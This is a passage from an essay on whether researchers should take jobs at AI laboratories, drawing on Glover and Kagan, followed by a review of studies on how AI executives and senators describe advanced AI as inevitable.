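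Her effect is smaller if the laboratory can replace her. If the next candidate is 95% as good and would leave AI if not hired, she is responsible for only a twentieth of the difference, or about 5,000 lives. But if that candidate would go to a rival laboratory instead, she adds nearly a whole researcher to the race. The fact that someone else would take the job is therefore a good excuse only if that person would not do similar work elsewhere.

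Sometimes one person makes no difference, for example when a company starts a new project only after hiring its fiftieth engineer. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) explains that such cases trouble people who judge acts only by their results, because each act seems harmless although many such acts together do harm. He answers that somebody has to trigger the project, and nobody knows in advance who it will be. An engineer with a one in fifty chance of triggering it should count a fiftieth of its expected harm against taking the job.

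Glover thinks the best reply to his scientist is to point to the side effects of his choice. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere that his replacement might not do. His colleagues may think better of weapons work if he accepts it and worse of it if he refuses. If he refuses, he can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did nothing to stop the bomb, but he then spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

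These considerations don't always favour refusing. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might have little influence to lose and much to gain. A researcher who would work on safety may also have a better case for joining than one who would make models more capable, especially if the laboratory would otherwise hire somebody less careful or leave the post empty. But she should be suspicious of any plan to slow the laboratory down from inside. Glover's scientist considers working just hard enough to keep his job, and Glover warns that constant deceit in one part of life is hard to keep out of the rest.

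The researcher may also ask what would happen if everyone reasoned as she does. If every candidate says "someone else will" and takes a job, every post is filled and each seems to be right, but the excuse would be false if they all refused. Glover doesn't think this settles the matter, because she could instead ask what would happen if everyone whose refusal would change nothing took the job, and the answer is that nothing would change. And if she ignores what others will really do, she may make a sacrifice that achieves nothing.

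He has more faith in what he calls spirals, in which each person's choice affects how others choose. A currency can collapse because each person who sells it makes others want to sell. Refusals could spread this way too, until a laboratory struggled to hire good people, though nobody can say in advance how many refusals that would take. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by promising to refuse only if, say, 500 others did too, so that nobody would give up a career for a protest that failed.

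Her remaining worry may be about complicity. Glover quotes Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can let the lie come into the world, but not through them. On this view, she should refuse to help build something she thinks may kill everyone, even if her refusal saves nobody. Glover is sceptical, because avoiding complicity can be self-indulgent when other people suffer as a result. He suggests that we admire the character of people who refuse, and then wrongly assume that they always act rightly.

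Avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing doesn't seem to be all that matters. If a researcher's safety work at an AI laboratory would make a disaster noticeably less likely, and she refused it to avoid association with the laboratory, her refusal would be hard to justify to the people she could have helped. But in most jobs she couldn't be sure of having that effect. If the consequences are too uncertain to decide the question, it seems reasonable for her to refuse work she thinks is wrong.

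### Beliefs that make themselves true

The sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. One of his examples was white American trade unionists who excluded black workers because they believed black workers would break strikes. Because the unions shut them out of other jobs, some black workers did become strikebreakers, and the unionists took this as proof that they had been right.

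Belief in an inevitable singularity could similarly help to bring it about. Investors who expect it put their money into AI, talented people join the companies that seem certain to succeed, and politicians don't write laws they expect to fail. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) draws on earlier research into how promises about a technology attract the money, staff and public acceptance that help fulfil them. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments treated AI as inevitable. Once a government has spent heavily on that assumption, it needs the investment to pay off, and stopping becomes harder.

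Clark ended his Oxford lecture by saying that a new world was there to be built, but only "if we choose to believe in it" and work on it together. He may have meant only the good version of that world. But if a good outcome depends on what people choose to believe, they have some power over which outcome they get.

A belief can help make itself true only when the outcome depends on what people do. Alchemists believed for centuries that they could turn lead into gold in their furnaces, but believing it did not make it possible. Even when people do control the outcome, confident expectations often fail. In the 1960s much of the aviation industry expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel, but Congress stopped funding the American one in 1971, and Concorde made its last flight in 2003. A warning of disaster can also frighten people into preventing it. One therefore has to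 show that belief in an inevitable singularity changes what people do, and whether the change makes a singularity more or less likely, as well as showing that people hold the belief.

### Studies of inevitability talk

Several recent studies examine how people in the AI debate make a singularity, or human-level AI, sound inevitable. Barkett closely read two essays from 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", comparing what each emphasised and left out. He argues that both make the arrival of such AI look like the next stage of history. Altman, for instance, moves from the Stone Age to the Agricultural, Industrial and Intelligence Ages, and sums up years of disputed research as "deep learning worked". Amodei presents AI as a faster way to a democratic future that humanity was already moving towards.

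Barkett acknowledges that he examined only two texts and has no evidence about how readers responded to them. Some of his readings are debatable. For example, Altman writes that "human will" paves the path to the Intelligence Age, which suggests that people have a choice.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) used a similar method on texts by AI executives. It found that the most common themes were a nearly utopian future and the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress, and argues that together these themes justify enormous investment. It apparently discusses a passage that Barkett also discusses, in which Altman says that "we have figured out" how to make computer chips from sand. Barkett thinks the passage hides human choice, but according to the earlier study, it explicitly gives people an active role, though in the service of technology. Because careful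 readers can disagree like this, the method is better at suggesting interpretations than at proving them.

Leach studied politicians as well as executives. She analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted statements into themes and found three that industry witnesses used often and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, it is inevitable, and it serves American values. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

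Her examples show that both groups talked this way, but not that the senators learned it from the industry. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken it from Dally. Blumenthal still pursued regulation despite his doubts about a pause. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced AI. Their proposal put pragmatic inevitability into practice and would have given the government considerable power over AI.

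Oldenburg and Papyshev found deterministic thinking even among opponents of the industry. They analysed texts from three camps: the institute that Yudkowsky founded, the investor Marc Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns against the present harms of AI. They argue that each text treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its solution. But "this will happen unless we act" is a warning, which would make no sense if the future were fixed. They also analysed only one text per camp and didn't try to explain how such ideas reach governments.

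### Whether a convenient claim can be true

The obvious reply to all these studies is that a claim can be both convenient and true. Barkett accepts this, writing that he is not arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong. The argument from competition has to be judged by what the competitors stand to gain and lose, whoever makes it. Vinge made it in 1993, when there was no AI industry like today's to defend. Opponents of AI also benefit from their beliefs, since a campaign for a ban would attract few donors if it admitted that a ban was impossible.

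A speaker's interests do affect how much weight their claims deserve. When the head of an AI company says that nobody can stop the technology, the statement alone is weak evidence, because they would have reason to say it whether or not it was true. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is stronger evidence. Wang arguably made one when he denied that superintelligence was inevitable while leading Meta's attempt to build it.

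Leach also points out that industry witnesses seemed to contradict themselves when they told senators that nobody could stop AI, but also that heavy regulation might hold it back. Both statements could be true if the witnesses meant that American rules would slow American companies while other countries carried on. In that case they object only to restraint by one country alone. They could support a limit that applied only once their foreign rivals had accepted it, and the companies would have given up nothing if those rivals never agreed.
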